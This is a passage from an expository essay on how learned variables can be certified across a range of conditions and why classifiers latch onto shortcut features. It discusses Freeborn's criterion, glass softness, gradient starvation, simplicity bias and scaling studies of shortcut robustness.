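Jørgensen, Gresele and Weichwald (2025), in *What is causal about causal models and representations?*, use an invented dialogue to show the same trap in experiments on cause and effect. Omar has measured two quantities, A and B, that tend to rise together, and Sofia is sure that A causes B. She tells Omar to force B to 5 and predicts that A will vary as before. He does so and finds that A is now always 1. Sofia answers that he must have interfered with A too, so the attempt doesn't count. Omar tries something else, A varies as before, and Sofia takes this as proof that she was right.

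If B had caused A, forcing B to 5 would have raised the average of A from 0 to 2.5 on Omar's data, and Sofia's rule would have discarded that result too. Jørgensen and colleagues prove that under such a rule, no experiment can refute a causal model that fits the original data. They discuss five other rules that avoid this circularity, each with advantages and drawbacks, and offer a framework for stating explicitly which rule an experimenter is using. Freeborn requires researchers to fix the range of irrelevant changes independently of the results they use as evidence.

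The range then needs some other justification, and the best one Freeborn finds is the renormalization group. Physicists can check a material's dimension, symmetry and range of interaction before they observe its large-scale behaviour, and the theory explains why materials that share these features behave alike near a critical point. Where no such theory exists, an account of the mechanism can justify the range, though less securely, provided that the evidence for that account doesn't come from the learned variable's past success.

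Even with a range fixed in advance, a certificate can fail because the evidence is bad. Suppose a developer tests a cow detector by pasting animals onto new backgrounds, and the cut-out cows have rougher edges than the cut-out camels. A detector that responds to rough edges would pass the test. A certificate can also fail because the range is wrong. The developer might declare the detector good for "any daylight photograph" after testing it thoroughly at twenty metres, but at five hundred metres a cow's outline is only a few pixels wide. The evidence is sound at twenty metres, but the developer wrongly treated distance as a change that makes no difference. Freeborn puts the range first because a certificate with the wrong range fails even if the evidence is perfect.

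### A variable that can be certified

Koch-Janusz and Ringel's network, which learned to coarse-grain a magnet, meets Freeborn's standard. The range comes from the theory of universality. Changes to the geometry of the grid are irrelevant, as are weak couplings between more distant spins. Temperature and magnetic field are relevant, and a change of dimension or symmetry puts the magnet outside the range.

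Freeborn combines two kinds of evidence that the learned variable works across this range. Gordon and colleagues proved that the type of compression the network was trained to do keeps the quantities whose correlations fade most slowly with distance. The network's results also matched known exponents in the Ising model and later in the dimer model.

Physicists recognised what the network computes as the majority rule for blocks of spins, but Freeborn argues that the certificate would hold even if they hadn't. This matters for neural networks in general, because people can rarely name what a representation contains. The certificate is still narrow, because the theorem describes an ideal compression that a trained network only approximates, and the worked cases are a few lattice models.

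### Softness, which cannot be certified yet

A glass forms when a liquid cools without crystallising. Its particles remain disordered and mostly stay put, but now and then a small group rearranges. Earlier studies had found only weak links between the arrangement of the particles and where they move next.

Schoenholz, Cubuk and colleagues (2015), in *A structural approach to relaxation in glassy liquids*, found a much stronger one. They simulated 10,000 particles and described each particle's surroundings by 166 numbers, such as the density of neighbours at a given distance. A linear classifier then learned to separate particles about to rearrange from particles that had long been still. Softness is a particle's signed distance from the classifier's dividing surface. About 90% of the particles about to rearrange had positive softness. (This is the share of moving particles that are soft,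 not the share of soft particles that move.)

The case for softness goes beyond prediction. The probability that a particle of softness S rearranges at temperature T fitted

P = exp(Σ − ΔE/T),

the standard form for a process that has to cross an energy barrier ΔE. Both terms fell almost linearly with softness, as ΔE = e₀ − e₁S and Σ = Σ₀ − Σ₁S. Softness therefore enters the exponent only as S(e₁/T − Σ₁), which vanishes at T = e₁/Σ₁. At that temperature softness should stop making a difference. Schoenholz and colleagues calculated the temperature for four densities, and it agreed closely with other researchers' measurements of where glassy behaviour sets in. In a follow-up, Schoenholz (2016), in *The Relationship Between Local Structure and Relaxation in Out-of-Equilibrium Glassy Systems*, reported that the relation between softness and motion stays the same while a glass ages, even though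 the softness of its particles changes.

Freeborn nevertheless holds that nobody can certify softness at present. Softness can be calculated, but nobody has shown which physical property the weighted sum represents, so nobody can derive from known physics where the relation should hold. There is also no agreed theory of glass that would set a range. Some theories explain the slowdown by how movement spreads from one region to the next and give local structure no comparable role. Defining the range as "similar glasses" would require specifying how they must be similar, and defining it as the glasses where softness has worked would repeat Sofia's rule.

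In *Disconnecting structure and dynamics in glassy thin films* (2016), Sussman, Schoenholz and colleagues simulated films about 30 particle diameters thick. Softness still identified about 84% of the rearranging particles near the middle of the film. Between 7 and 13 diameters from the middle, motion sped up tenfold, but average softness did not change. The team then trained classifiers, including neural networks, to tell particles near the middle from particles nearer the surface by their local surroundings. The classifiers did no better than chance.

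Softness ignores a particle's distance to the surface, and the particle's immediate surroundings contain no detectable trace of that distance. If physicists had classed the distance as irrelevant beforehand, the results from the films would show that softness is a proxy. If they had classed it as relevant, the results would only show a limit on where softness applies. Sussman and colleagues suggest that the surface mainly affects a part of the process that doesn't depend on structure, which favours treating the distance as relevant. But they suggested this after the result, so it would need a new test before it could be used to defend softness.

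The evidence for the barrier interpretation can also mislead. In *Machine learning that predicts well may not learn the correct physical descriptions*, Swain, Ridout and Nemenman (2024) ran the same procedure on a toy model whose true barriers they had set. With a million training examples and independent inputs, the procedure recovered the barriers. With a thousand examples, it underestimated them by nearly 15%, yet it predicted rearrangements with 94% accuracy, one percentage point below the best achieved, and the straight-line plots used as evidence looked just as good. When they added inputs that were correlated with the true causes but had no effect on the barrier, the estimates stayed too low even with a million examples. Removing the least influential inputs one at a time helped identify the right set.

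These results weaken the inference from accurate prediction to a physical barrier, but they don't show that softness is a proxy. Swain and colleagues varied the training data and the inputs, not the physical conditions of a real glass. Freeborn therefore recommends suspending judgement until there is further evidence. For instance, a theory might predict that a change in density alters how many particles are soft but not the barrier relation, and derive from this a measurable effect that wasn't used to fit softness. Ridout, Tah and Liu have built a model of this kind, although in Freeborn's view its domain is still too unsettled for a certificate.

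Unlike a physicist, someone who has to decide this month whether to deploy a predictor can't wait for that. The practical equivalent of suspending judgement is to restrict the predictor to conditions close to those already tested.

### Does the system or the user decide what is relevant?

Freeborn relies on physical theory to decide which changes should make no difference. Fields outside physics often lack such a theory, and researchers disagree about what to use instead.

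John Wentworth, who works on the theory of abstraction, looks for the answer in the system itself. *Public Static*, his main statement of the idea, begins with a user who has a set of questions and keeps only the information that bears on them. Wentworth calls this a kind of cheating because someone can always pick questions that a given summary answers, so any summary would count as a good one. Freeborn worries about the same circularity.

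Wentworth's solution is to replace the chosen questions with everything far away. Let X be the detailed state of some part of the world, f(X) a summary of it, and Y any variable that X reaches only through many noisy steps. The summary is adequate if

P(Y | X) = P(Y | f(X))

for every such Y. Noise along the way destroys most of the detail in X, so f(X) can be short. On a computer chip, 0.01 volts and 0.02 volts both count as a logical zero, and the difference between them is lost within a few microns. To predict the path of the sun, an astronomer needs another star's total mass, momentum and centre of mass, but not how the mass is spread inside it.

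This view is attractive because it doesn't depend on who is asking. People with quite different aims all find the temperature of a gas useful, because it is what survives. *Natural Latents* (2025), a later paper by Wentworth and David Lorell, gives necessary and sufficient conditions for a variable in one agent's model to be guaranteed a counterpart in another's. Roughly, the variable must account for all the dependence between parts of the system and be possible to work out without relying on any single part.

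Someone still has to decide what counts as far away. An engineer looking for a faulty transistor cares about the voltages that the summary drops. Even at a distance, a detail can still matter if someone chooses actions that carry its effects outwards. In the Rowhammer attack on computer memory, a program reads one row of cells repeatedly until the electrical disturbance flips bits in a neighbouring row, so a detail that noise usually wipes out changes the program's results.

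Causal feature learning also relies on the system, but it uses experiments instead of distance. In *Multi-Level Cause-Effect Systems*, Chalupka, Perona and Eberhardt (2016) put two detailed inputs in the same class if setting either one produces the same distribution of outcomes. They put two outcomes in the same class if the two are equally likely under every input the experimenter sets. These classes give the coarsest description that keeps all the information about what causes what. If the outcome is the name a person gives to the animal in a photograph, a cow on grass and the same cow on sand belong in the same class, however rarely the second occurs in the data.

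Chalupka and colleagues tried this on 100 simulated neurons that respond to images. A horizontal bar in the image triggered a pulse with probability 0.8, and a vertical bar triggered a rhythm with the same probability. Some of the neurons also produced a strong rhythm half the time, whatever the image. Ordinary clustering would have split the recordings by this unrelated rhythm. The causal method was not affected by it and recovered the four true classes of image: horizontal bar, vertical bar, both and neither.

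In *Causal Feature Learning for Utility-Maximizing Agents*, Kinney and Watson (2020) object that this procedure can keep distinctions nobody needs and erase ones everybody cares about. Their alternative, pragmatic causal feature learning, takes the user's preferences as an extra input. It groups outcomes that the user values equally whatever the cause, and divides actions into those that are best for the user and those that are not. They illustrate the disagreement with invented figures for smoking and age at death. The last column shows the average value of each option to a hypothetical smoker, calculated from the values Kinney and Watson assign.

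| Habit | Dies before 50 | 50–69 | 70–89 | 90 or later | Average value |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Marlboro | 2.6% | 25% | 69.8% | 2.6% | 1,772 |
| Other brands | 2.4% | 25% | 70.2% | 2.4% | 1,729 |
| No smoking | 0.1% | 5% | 94.8% | 0.1% | 1,947 |

The causal method separates Marlboro from other brands because of differences of at most 0.4 percentage points. It merges death before 50 with death after 90 because the two are equally likely in every row. The pragmatic method merges the brands because neither is the best choice, and it separates early from late death because people value them very differently.

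Merging early and late death does less damage than it seems. The two are equally likely within the merged class, so anyone can recover their separate probabilities by halving the total, and the smoker would still make the right choice. But the merger ruins a prediction about a particular person, since "before 50 or after 90" is useless to a doctor or an insurer. It also requires the two probabilities to be exactly equal, which would rarely happen in real data, though an algorithm that groups similar probabilities could make the same mistake when they are nearly equal.

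The pragmatic method merges all the options that are less than best, however far apart they are. If the best option disappears, the merged description can't rank the rest. For example, it can't help a smoker who is unable to quit choose a brand, although the table shows a difference of 43 units. A description fitted to one decision can fail when the available choices change, much as a predictor fitted to one set of photographs can fail on another.

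Kinney and Watson consider the complaint that their pragmatic method only reflects users' own interests, and reply that discovery always serves some goal. Their reanalysis of 13,140 weeks of Pacific wind and sea temperature data supports them up to a point. The causal method found four wind patterns, including those that bring El Niño and La Niña. For a user who wants the sea to stay near 26 °C, the pragmatic method found only one distinct pattern, an extreme form of the El Niño winds. Both descriptions come from the same data, and which is better depends on the user's goal.

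The two views conflict less once the target is fixed. A scientist who cares only about the neurons' pulse can ignore vertical bars, and Chalupka and colleagues allow for such simplified variables. But the scientist can't choose to treat vertical bars as the cause of the pulse. Showing a vertical bar has no definite effect, because the probability of a pulse is then 0 or 0.8, depending on whether a horizontal bar is also present.

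*But Where do the Variables of my Causal Model come from?* illustrates this with cholesterol. Total cholesterol is the sum of two types, LDL and HDL, which have opposite effects on heart disease in the paper's medically simplified example. A total of 200 could be 160 of LDL and 40 of HDL, or 120 and 80, with different risks. Total cholesterol would be a good variable for a disease that depended only on the total.

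The user's purpose therefore determines the target and which errors are tolerable, and the system then determines which variables can be dropped for that target. A purpose can be an independent ground in Freeborn's sense if the user states it before the test. When a developer can't list the eventual uses, as with a world model meant for many tasks, purpose helps little and Wentworth's approach is more useful.

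### Writing the range down

The statement can be short. It names the target and the use, lists the changes that should not matter and the changes that should, and gives a ground for each. A developer might fill it in like this for the animal photographs:

| Entry | Statement | Ground |
|---|---|---|
| Target | Species of the animal, cow or camel | The farm's records list animals by species |
| Use | Counting animals at farms and zoos, in clear daylight, from within 50 metres | The cameras cover only these places and distances |
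| Should not matter | Grass, sand or concrete behind the animal | Moving an animal does not change its species |
| Should not matter | The proportion of cows to camels | At this distance the outline identifies the species, however common it is |
| Should matter | A camel in place of a cow, with the same background | The species has changed, so the answer must change |
| Should matter | Fog, or a distance of more than 50 metres | The outline blurs, so the link between image and species weakens |

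The predictor should respond differently to the last two entries. When a camel replaces the cow, the outline still indicates the species, so the output should change. In fog, the outline may no longer indicate the species, so a correct answer isn't guaranteed and the predictor should become less confident.

"The model scored well on these photographs" can't appear in the column of grounds, because the range is supposed to test that result. The grounds in this table come from ordinary knowledge about animals and cameras. They are weaker than the theory behind the magnet, but they don't depend on the predictor. For the food-stamp model, the ground could be the law. If two states have different eligibility rules, a change of state belongs among the changes that matter.

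Some changes will be hard to classify. For example, nobody may know whether the detector can handle the outline of a new breed of cow. The developer should list such a change as undecided and not use the predictor on cases that involve it until someone finds a reason to classify it one way or the other.

Freeborn also asks which failures would count against the claim, and the developer should answer before testing begins. If the detector then fails on concrete, the developer may restrict its use to grass and sand, but the claim that it works there is a new, narrower one, and the original has still failed.

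## How training settles which features a classifier uses

Listing the input changes that shouldn't affect a classifier's output has no effect on training. Training adjusts a network's weights to lower the loss on the training examples. If several features would lower the loss, the one that lowers it fastest tends to end up controlling the output, whether or not the developer intended this.

### How one feature starves another

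Most classifiers train on log loss. For two classes labelled +1 and −1, the network outputs a single number, and the margin m is that number multiplied by the label. A positive margin means a correct answer, and a large one means a confident answer. With natural logarithms, the loss on an example is

log(1 + e^(−m)).

Gradient descent, the standard training method, changes the weights in proportion to the slope of this loss. At margin m, the size of the slope is 1/(1 + e^m), which is also the probability the network gives to the wrong answer. It is 0.5 at margin 0, 0.27 at margin 1, 0.047 at margin 3 and 0.0067 at margin 5. An example that the network already classifies correctly and confidently therefore has almost no effect on the weights.

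Suppose a simple model of the cow and camel photographs multiplies each of two features by a weight and adds the results. The background fills most of the picture, so its value is +3 for grass and −3 for sand. The shape's value is +1 for a cow and −1 for a camel. The two features always agree in training, and both weights start at zero. Each training step changes a weight in proportion to the size of its feature, so the background's weight grows three times as fast. That weight is then multiplied by a value three times as large, so the background contributes nine times as much to the sum as the shape does.

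| Length of training | Background's contribution to the margin | Shape's contribution | Shape's contribution if there were no background |
|---|---|---|---|
| Until the margin reaches 5 | 4.5 | 0.50 | 2.6 |
| Ten times as long | 6.6 | 0.73 | 5.0 |

The model could have learned the shape, but learning the background lowered the loss first, and the remaining gradient was too small to drive much more learning. Researchers call this gradient starvation. For a cow on sand, the model from the first row has a margin of 0.5 − 4.5 = −4, so it assigns 98% probability to "camel".

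Starvation in this simple form can't be the whole explanation, because the Waterbirds networks relied heavily on the background even though 5% of their training images were exceptions. That should have been enough to prevent the problem. A cow on sand with a margin of −4 has a slope of 0.98, about 150 times that of an ordinary photograph at margin 5. If 5% of the photographs were exceptions like this, they would influence the weights more than the other 95% put together and push the model towards the shape.

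### The theorem and spectral decoupling

Pezeshki, Kaba and colleagues (2020) made the mechanism precise in *Gradient Starvation*. They trained a network with 500 hidden units to separate two classes of points on a plane, and it learned a curved boundary that used both coordinates. Then they shifted the points slightly, so that a straight line could just separate the classes. The network now used the horizontal coordinate and ignored the vertical one, although this put the boundary very close to some of the points. Longer training, a penalty on large weights (weight decay), a different optimiser and a different architecture all failed to restore the curved boundary.

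A feature in their theory is a direction in the space of the network's weights, and it need not correspond to anything with a name. Its strength s measures how far a change of weights in that direction moves the outputs. The network's response z measures how much the outputs depend on the feature. Feature 1 starves feature 2 if

dz₂*/d(s₁²) < 0,

where the star marks the end of training. In words, making feature 1 stronger leaves the trained network less responsive to feature 2, although feature 2 itself hasn't changed.

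Pezeshki and colleagues prove that the stronger of two features limits how much a network learns about the weaker one. They assume a two-class task, log loss with a little weight decay, and a network so wide that its output stays nearly linear in its weights. They also assume that individual examples contain some of both features, and they treat this overlap as small.

Their remedy, spectral decoupling, replaces weight decay with a penalty on the network's outputs:

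Σ log(1 + e^(−mᵢ)) + (λ/2) Σ mᵢ².

To show what this changes, they rewrite training as an equivalent problem about the slopes themselves. Let α be the list of slopes for all the examples. Under weight decay it follows

α′ = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α U S² Uᵀ/λ],

where η is the learning rate, U records how much of each feature each example contains, and S holds the strengths. The last term ties the examples together, so a strong feature that many of them share pulls all their slopes down at once. Under spectral decoupling the strengths cancel, leaving

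α′ = η [log((1 − α)/α) − α/λ].

Each example's slope now changes independently of the others. The process settles when the bracket is zero, and log((1 − α)/α) is the margin, so every example ends at the same margin, about 3.4 when λ = 0.01.

The penalty can't help when two features agree on every example. In the cow and camel model, each photograph pushes the weights in the same direction, so the split stays nine to one regardless of the margin.

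Spectral decoupling reached 68.4% test accuracy on coloured handwritten digits, compared with 23.7% for ordinary training and 73.0% for a network trained on grey digits. The task was to classify each digit as below 5 or not, and the colour matched the label in 80–90% of training images but only 10% of test images. The decoupled network still learned the colour, but its predictions from colour were less confident, so the digit could outweigh them. Starvation may not be the only reason ordinary training relied on colour, because a quarter of the labels were deliberately wrong. This made the colour a better guide than the digit in training, and an ideal predictor for those data would have relied on it. The experimenters also had access to the test conditions when they chose the strength of the penalty.

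They then used CelebA, a dataset of celebrity photographs, with the task of recognising blond hair. Blond men make up under 1% of the training images. A variant of the penalty with four adjustable settings raised worst-group accuracy from 40.4% to 83.2%, but much of that gain reflects a weak baseline. In *Don't blame Dataset Shift! Shortcut Learning due to Gradients and Cross Entropy*, Puli, Zhang and colleagues (2023) tuned the learning rate and weight decay carefully, and ordinary training reached 72.8% and spectral decoupling 81.4%. That tuning used group labels. Without them, the figures were 57.5% and 70.3%, so spectral decoupling still helped, but by about 13 points instead of 43.

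### Predictivity and availability

In this theory, a feature's strength combines two properties that Hermann and colleagues separated. Predictivity is how reliably the feature indicates the label, and availability is how easily a model can extract it from the input.

They generated data from two hidden numbers, a shortcut z_s and a core feature z_c. Each is normally distributed with variance 1 around +μ for one class and −μ for the other. The predictivity is the chance that the number's sign matches the label, so μ = 1.28 gives 90% and μ = 1.04 gives 85%. The network sees neither number directly. Its input is a list of 100 values,

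x = a_s z_s w_s + a_c z_c w_c,

where w_s and w_c are random directions and a_s and a_c are the amplifications. Raising a_s makes the shortcut more available without changing its predictivity.

Some reliance on the shortcut is justified, because the shortcut carries information that the core feature lacks. Hermann and colleagues therefore compared each network with the optimal classifier for the same data. They tested both on a grid of 900 combinations of z_s and z_c. They scored reliance from −1 (only the core feature affects the answer) to +1 (only the shortcut does). The shortcut bias is the network's score minus the optimal classifier's.

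When both features were 90% predictive, networks relied more on the more amplified one. When the shortcut was 85% predictive and amplified 64 times as much as the core feature, networks still showed a clear shortcut bias, which was larger in deeper networks. Hermann and colleagues conclude that a network can prefer the less predictive feature if it is available enough. A positive bias alone does not show this, because bias is measured relative to the optimal classifier. At these settings, that classifier gives the core feature about 2.5 times the weight of the shortcut and scores roughly −0.67, so a network relies mainly on the shortcut only if its bias exceeds 0.67.

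Linear models showed almost none of the bias, while a single hidden layer of nonlinear units was enough to produce it. The cow and camel model above is linear and still relied on the background, but its two features always indicated the same label. In Hermann and colleagues' data, each feature sometimes indicates the wrong label. The resulting errors keep the slopes large until a linear model's weights reach their best values, and amplification mainly affects how long that takes.

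They also analysed very wide networks with one hidden layer. In a linear network, changing the amplification of either feature has the same effect. In a network of ReLU units, the most common nonlinear kind, the first difference between the features has the sign of

a_s²μ_s² − a_c²μ_c².

Under this formula, the classifier favours the shortcut once a_sμ_s exceeds a_cμ_c. An 85% feature overtakes a 90% one when its amplification is 1.24 times as large. The formula shows the direction of the bias but not its size, because the derivation relies on several approximations and the difference first appears in a ninth derivative.

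In images, making an object larger amplifies the feature it carries. Hermann and colleagues trained ResNet-18, a standard image network, on pictures of a circle and a square whose colours carried the two features. When both features were equally predictive, the network's bias towards the circle increased with the circle's relative size. When the circle was four times as large as the square, the network was biased towards it even if it was less predictive.

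This may explain why backgrounds often become shortcuts. On Waterbirds, with the bird 99% predictive, making the background more predictive reduced accuracy on mismatched images much more than it would for an optimal classifier. Enlarging the bird, removing patches of the background or removing its colour all raised accuracy. The effect also appeared in networks pretrained on ImageNet.

### Extreme simplicity bias

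Before 2020, researchers mostly saw neural networks' preference for simple rules as an advantage, because it seemed to explain why large networks don't overfit. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) showed how strong the preference can be in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They measured a feature's simplicity by the number of straight pieces a boundary needs to classify perfectly using that feature alone. A simple feature needs one piece, with one class below it and the other above. In a "slab" feature, the classes alternate in bands, so five bands need four pieces.

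Researchers trained networks on data with one simple feature and many five-band features, each of which determined the label on its own. They then shuffled feature values between examples. Shuffling the simple feature reduced accuracy to chance, while shuffling all the five-band features left it unchanged, even when there were 249 of them. Networks trained without the simple feature reached 100% accuracy, so they were able to learn the five-band features.

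The composite images described earlier, with a digit above a photograph of a car or truck, come from the same paper. Four standard image networks ignored the photograph, although one of them could classify the photographs alone with 95.4% accuracy. Neither combining networks into ensembles nor training them on deliberately perturbed inputs made them use the complex features.

In one test, the simple feature was only 95% predictive and the seven-band features were perfect. The networks still relied on the simple feature and reached about 95% accuracy on new data, when they could have reached 100%. Their training accuracy was between 98% and almost 100%, so they had fitted most of the examples that the simple feature got wrong without learning the seven-band pattern that explains them. Simplicity bias therefore reduced accuracy even without a distribution shift.

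Morwani, Batra and colleagues (2023), in *Simplicity Bias in 1-Hidden Layer Neural Networks*, proved that if a straight boundary can separate the classes, a network with one hidden layer depends mainly on the direction that separates them, however many complex features are present. Tsoy and Konstantinov (2024), in *Simplicity Bias of Two-Layer Networks beyond Linearly Separable Data*, studied data with an exclusive-or pattern and found that the bias toward simple features grows stronger late in training. They suggest, with support from experiments on images, that features from the middle of training may transfer better to new conditions.

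The extreme result may not be inevitable. *From the Loss Landscape to Diverse Feature Learning in Neural Networks* (2026) revisits the composite images and reports a way to find networks that attend to the car or truck, based on the networks' highest-ranked components. The definition of simplicity also matters. On images whose classes differ in texture, *Low-Frequency Shortcuts in Texture-Driven Visual Learning* (2026) found networks that relied on a few coarse patterns of light and dark even though fine patterns predicted the label better. It attributes this to gradient starvation of many fine components by a few coarse ones.

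### Large margins or large eigenvalues

Puli and colleagues asked why networks use shortcuts even when the core feature determines the label perfectly and the training set contains exceptions to the shortcut. In their simplest experiment, a linear model received 300 inputs per example: the label itself, a shortcut that matched the label 90% of the time and was ten times as large, and 298 inputs of random noise. After training on 1,000 examples, the model classified all of them correctly. Its accuracy was below 40% on test data where the shortcut matched the label only 10% of the time.

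The explanation rests on a known property of log loss. If a linear boundary separates the training classes perfectly, gradient descent moves towards the solution with the smallest sum of squared weights among those that give every example a margin of at least 1. The core feature has the value ±1, so using it alone needs a weight of 1, which is 1 when squared. The shortcut has the value ±10, so it needs a weight of only 0.1, which is 0.01 when squared, but it gives the wrong answer on the exceptions.

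The model can correct the exceptions one at a time using the noise. Each example's noise is nearly unique, so a small weight along it changes the output for that example and hardly affects the rest. An exception needs its margin moved from −1 to +1, which with D noise inputs adds about 4/D to the squared size of the weights. With 10 exceptions and 3,000 noise inputs, this adds 0.013 and brings the total to about 0.02. Compensating for the small disturbances to other examples raises the total to about 0.04, still far below the 1 needed to use the core feature. Since memorising the exceptions takes smaller weights, they never force the model to learn the core feature.

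Puli and colleagues prove that the final model depends more on the shortcut than on the core feature when the shortcut is large enough, there are enough noise inputs and the exceptions make up less than a tenth of the data. This can happen even when the model has no more weights than examples. The noise also explains why their linear model relied on the shortcut while Hermann and colleagues' did not. Hermann and colleagues' data varied in only two directions, so their model had no noise it could use to memorise exceptions.

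They argue that the earlier explanations are incomplete. Simplicity bias describes which features a network learns first, but doesn't explain why it fails to learn better ones later. It also can't explain a preference between two equally simple features, as in the linear experiment. An assumption behind the gradient starvation theory fails in that experiment, yet spectral decoupling still works there. They attribute its success to equalising the margins. A linear model with fewer weights than examples can have the same margin on every training example only if it uses the core feature alone.

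They tested four losses that discourage large margins, including spectral decoupling. The table gives worst-group accuracy when group labels are available for tuning. The third dataset contains online comments, where mentions of particular demographic groups serve as a shortcut for predicting toxicity.

| Dataset | Ordinary training | Range across the four losses |
|---|---|---|
| CelebA | 72.8% | 79.4–82.8% |
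| Waterbirds | 70.8% | 75.9–80.5% |
| CivilComments | 60.1% | 67.8–69.9% |

All four losses helped on every dataset, but the best Waterbirds result is still well below the 94% that Kirichenko and colleagues' networks reached on plain grey backgrounds, so something other than the margin may also matter.

Lim, Kim and Moon (2026), in *Shortcut Features as Top Eigenfunctions of NTK*, use the network's neural tangent kernel (NTK) to explain shortcut features. For every pair of examples, the kernel measures how much a training step on one changes the output for the other. It can be broken down into independent patterns of output across the examples, each with an eigenvalue λ. Under squared-error loss in a very wide network, the error along a pattern shrinks as e^(−ηλt), where η is the learning rate and t is training time. If one pattern has ten times the eigenvalue of another, the network will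 have learned 99% of the first when it has learned only 37% of the second.

For linear networks, and data that fall into clusters, Lim and colleagues show that directions associated with large clusters have large eigenvalues. In a biased dataset the large clusters are the ones where the shortcut matches the label, so the network learns the shortcut first. This alone would affect only the speed of learning, but they also calculated how much each direction matters once training has finished. If the clusters' average inputs have length 1 and point in perpendicular directions, the size of the weight on a cluster's direction is

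π/(σ² + π),

where π is the cluster's share of the data and σ² is the spread within clusters. Take a dataset like Waterbirds, where each matching combination makes up 47.5% of the images and each mismatched one 2.5%. With σ² = 1 the weights are 0.32 and 0.024, a thirteenfold difference. With σ² = 0.001 they are 0.998 and 0.96, almost the same.

Controlling the margin doesn't remove the preference for large clusters. Spectral decoupling leaves a linear network's boundary unchanged under squared error. Under log loss, a very strong penalty moves the boundary towards the squared-error one, which still favours the large clusters. Lim and colleagues saw the same behaviour in a small experiment with a nonlinear network.

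The two accounts assume different data. In Puli and colleagues' experiment, one input equals the label exactly, so a model that fits the labels with equal margins has to use that input. In Lim and colleagues' clusters, every direction is noisy, so no single feature fits the labels exactly and the best compromise favours the majority. Both effects could occur in the same network trained on Waterbirds, because a bird's species determines the label but the features a network extracts from the pixels are noisy. Controlling the margin would then help without solving the problem, which is consistent with Puli and colleagues' results.

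The evidence for the kernel account in realistic networks is weaker. Lim and colleagues found that shortcut labels matched the leading kernel patterns of a ResNet-18 better than the true labels did, on both Waterbirds and CelebA. But they had chosen these labels by inspecting the network's predictions, so some agreement was likely from the start. A cleaner test used a small patch added to images of digits as the shortcut. As the patch grew from 1 × 1 to 7 × 7 pixels, it matched the leading patterns more closely.

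Neither account deals with the randomness of training. In *Deciphering Shortcut Learning from an Evolutionary Game Theory Perspective*, Li, Gai and Zhang (2026) found that a network trained on coloured digits learned the colour early and the digit later. Computing each training step from fewer examples, which makes the steps noisier, reduced the shortcut bias. Adding noise to the images increased it, even though the noise contained no information about the label. Their theory reproduces these effects, but assumes that separate parts of the network already handle the two features.

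### When the bias helps

The same mechanism can protect a network from overfitting. Pezeshki and colleagues point out that if the dominant feature remains reliable when the network is used, starvation stops the network from learning weaker features that might be chance patterns in the training set. In Nguyen and colleagues' calculations, removing the weakest features improved regression for a similar reason.

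Marty, Elmoznino and colleagues (2026), in *A Compression Perspective on Simplicity Bias*, offer a way to predict when the bias helps and when it hurts. They treat training as a search for the shortest description of the labels. The description has to include the rule itself and then correct the rule's mistakes, so a rule p costs

L(p) + N × D(p),

where L(p) is the number of bits needed to write the rule down, N is the number of training examples, and D(p) is the average number of extra bits per example that the rule needs compared with perfect knowledge of the probabilities.

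In the cow and camel photographs, D is zero for the shape and 0.286 bits for the background when the background matches the animal 95% of the time. If the shape rule takes 10,000 more bits to write down, the background rule gives the shorter description until N reaches 10,000/0.286, or about 35,000 photographs. After that, the shape rule gives the shorter description.

More data can also make a network less robust. If each farm's camera leaves its own faint watermark and the proportion of cows differs between farms, a model that memorises the watermarks can predict slightly better when the shape is unclear, but the memorised patterns are useless at a new farm. Simplicity bias keeps the model using the shape until there are enough photographs for the gain in accuracy to justify the more complicated rule, at which point the model starts using the watermarks. Marty and colleagues therefore expect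 networks to learn the robust rule within a range of dataset sizes, with simple shortcuts below that range and complicated, unreliable cues above it. They report that networks trained on coloured, watermarked digits changed features in the order the theory predicts. Real networks don't compute description lengths, so the theory is more useful for predicting the direction of a change than for calculating how many photographs a developer needs.

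The trade-off also appears between types of network. Paren (2026), in *Sometimes less is more*, used strings of bits labelled by whether a hidden half of the positions contains an odd or even number of ones. Longer strings make this rule less available but no less predictive. Transformers coped better with unreliable labels but struggled to learn long rules, even highly predictive ones. Plain fully connected networks did the opposite. The transformers had about 35 times as many weights at the same width setting and used forms of regularisation that the plain networks lacked, so the architecture may not account for all of the difference.

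### Larger models and more data

A larger network can represent more features, and a broader training set should contain more exceptions to any one shortcut. The evidence from 2026 supports the second idea more than the first.

*Scaling Vision-Language Models Is Not Enough to Mitigate Bias* (Sarridis, Kompatsiaris and Papadopoulos, 2026) compared 194 public models that match images with text, ranging from 63 million to 3.6 billion parameters. The models classified the test images without further training, so any shortcuts came from their original web data. ImageNet measured ordinary accuracy. CelebA tested one shortcut, the link between sex and hair colour. UrbanCars tested two at once, the background and a nearby object, by showing city and country cars with city or country backgrounds and objects, such as a traffic light or a cow.

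The first two rows of the table show rank correlations, where 1 means two rankings agree completely and 0 means they are unrelated. The last row comes from comparisons of image networks that differed only in size.

| | ImageNet accuracy | CelebA worst group | UrbanCars worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correlation with model size | 0.68 | 0.48 | 0.05 |
| Correlation with amount of training data | 0.59 | 0.57 | 0.41 |
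| Average change when only size increases | +2.6 points | −0.6 points | −4.2 points |

Larger models were more accurate on ordinary images, but they were not reliably better at resisting shortcuts. Resistance improved in 12 comparisons and declined in 13, with an average fall of 4.2 points. In one family, moving to the next size up cut worst-group accuracy on UrbanCars from 82.4% to 34.4%. The correlation between model size and accuracy was 0.52 for cars whose background and object both matched, but 0.16 when both conflicted. Size therefore seems to help mainly when the context is reliable.

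The result depends somewhat on how the text prompts are worded. With a different set of prompts, the correlation between model size and UrbanCars accuracy rose to 0.19, still below the 0.49 correlation between the amount of data and accuracy. The largest of these models are also small by the standards of late 2026, so the study can't rule out an improvement at greater scale.

Sarridis and colleagues also credit careful selection of the training data with gains of up to 25 points. That figure comes from UrbanCars, where models trained on one curated dataset averaged 78.7% and models trained on an unfiltered dataset of similar size averaged 54.1%. But models trained on another curated dataset of similar size averaged 49.7%, and at the scale of a billion images, filtered and unfiltered data from the same source both gave 62.0%. These averages mix different types of model, so they don't isolate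 the effect of curation. Selection can help, but a developer can't assume that a filtered dataset is free of the shortcuts that matter for a particular use.

More data is not always enough either. When Paren doubled the width of a transformer, gave it 30 times as many examples and doubled the number of training steps, the model did worse on the hidden-rule task. Its accuracy on the training data was also low, so the cause was slow learning, not overfitting. Increasing the steps in proportion to the data reduced the problem but didn't remove it.

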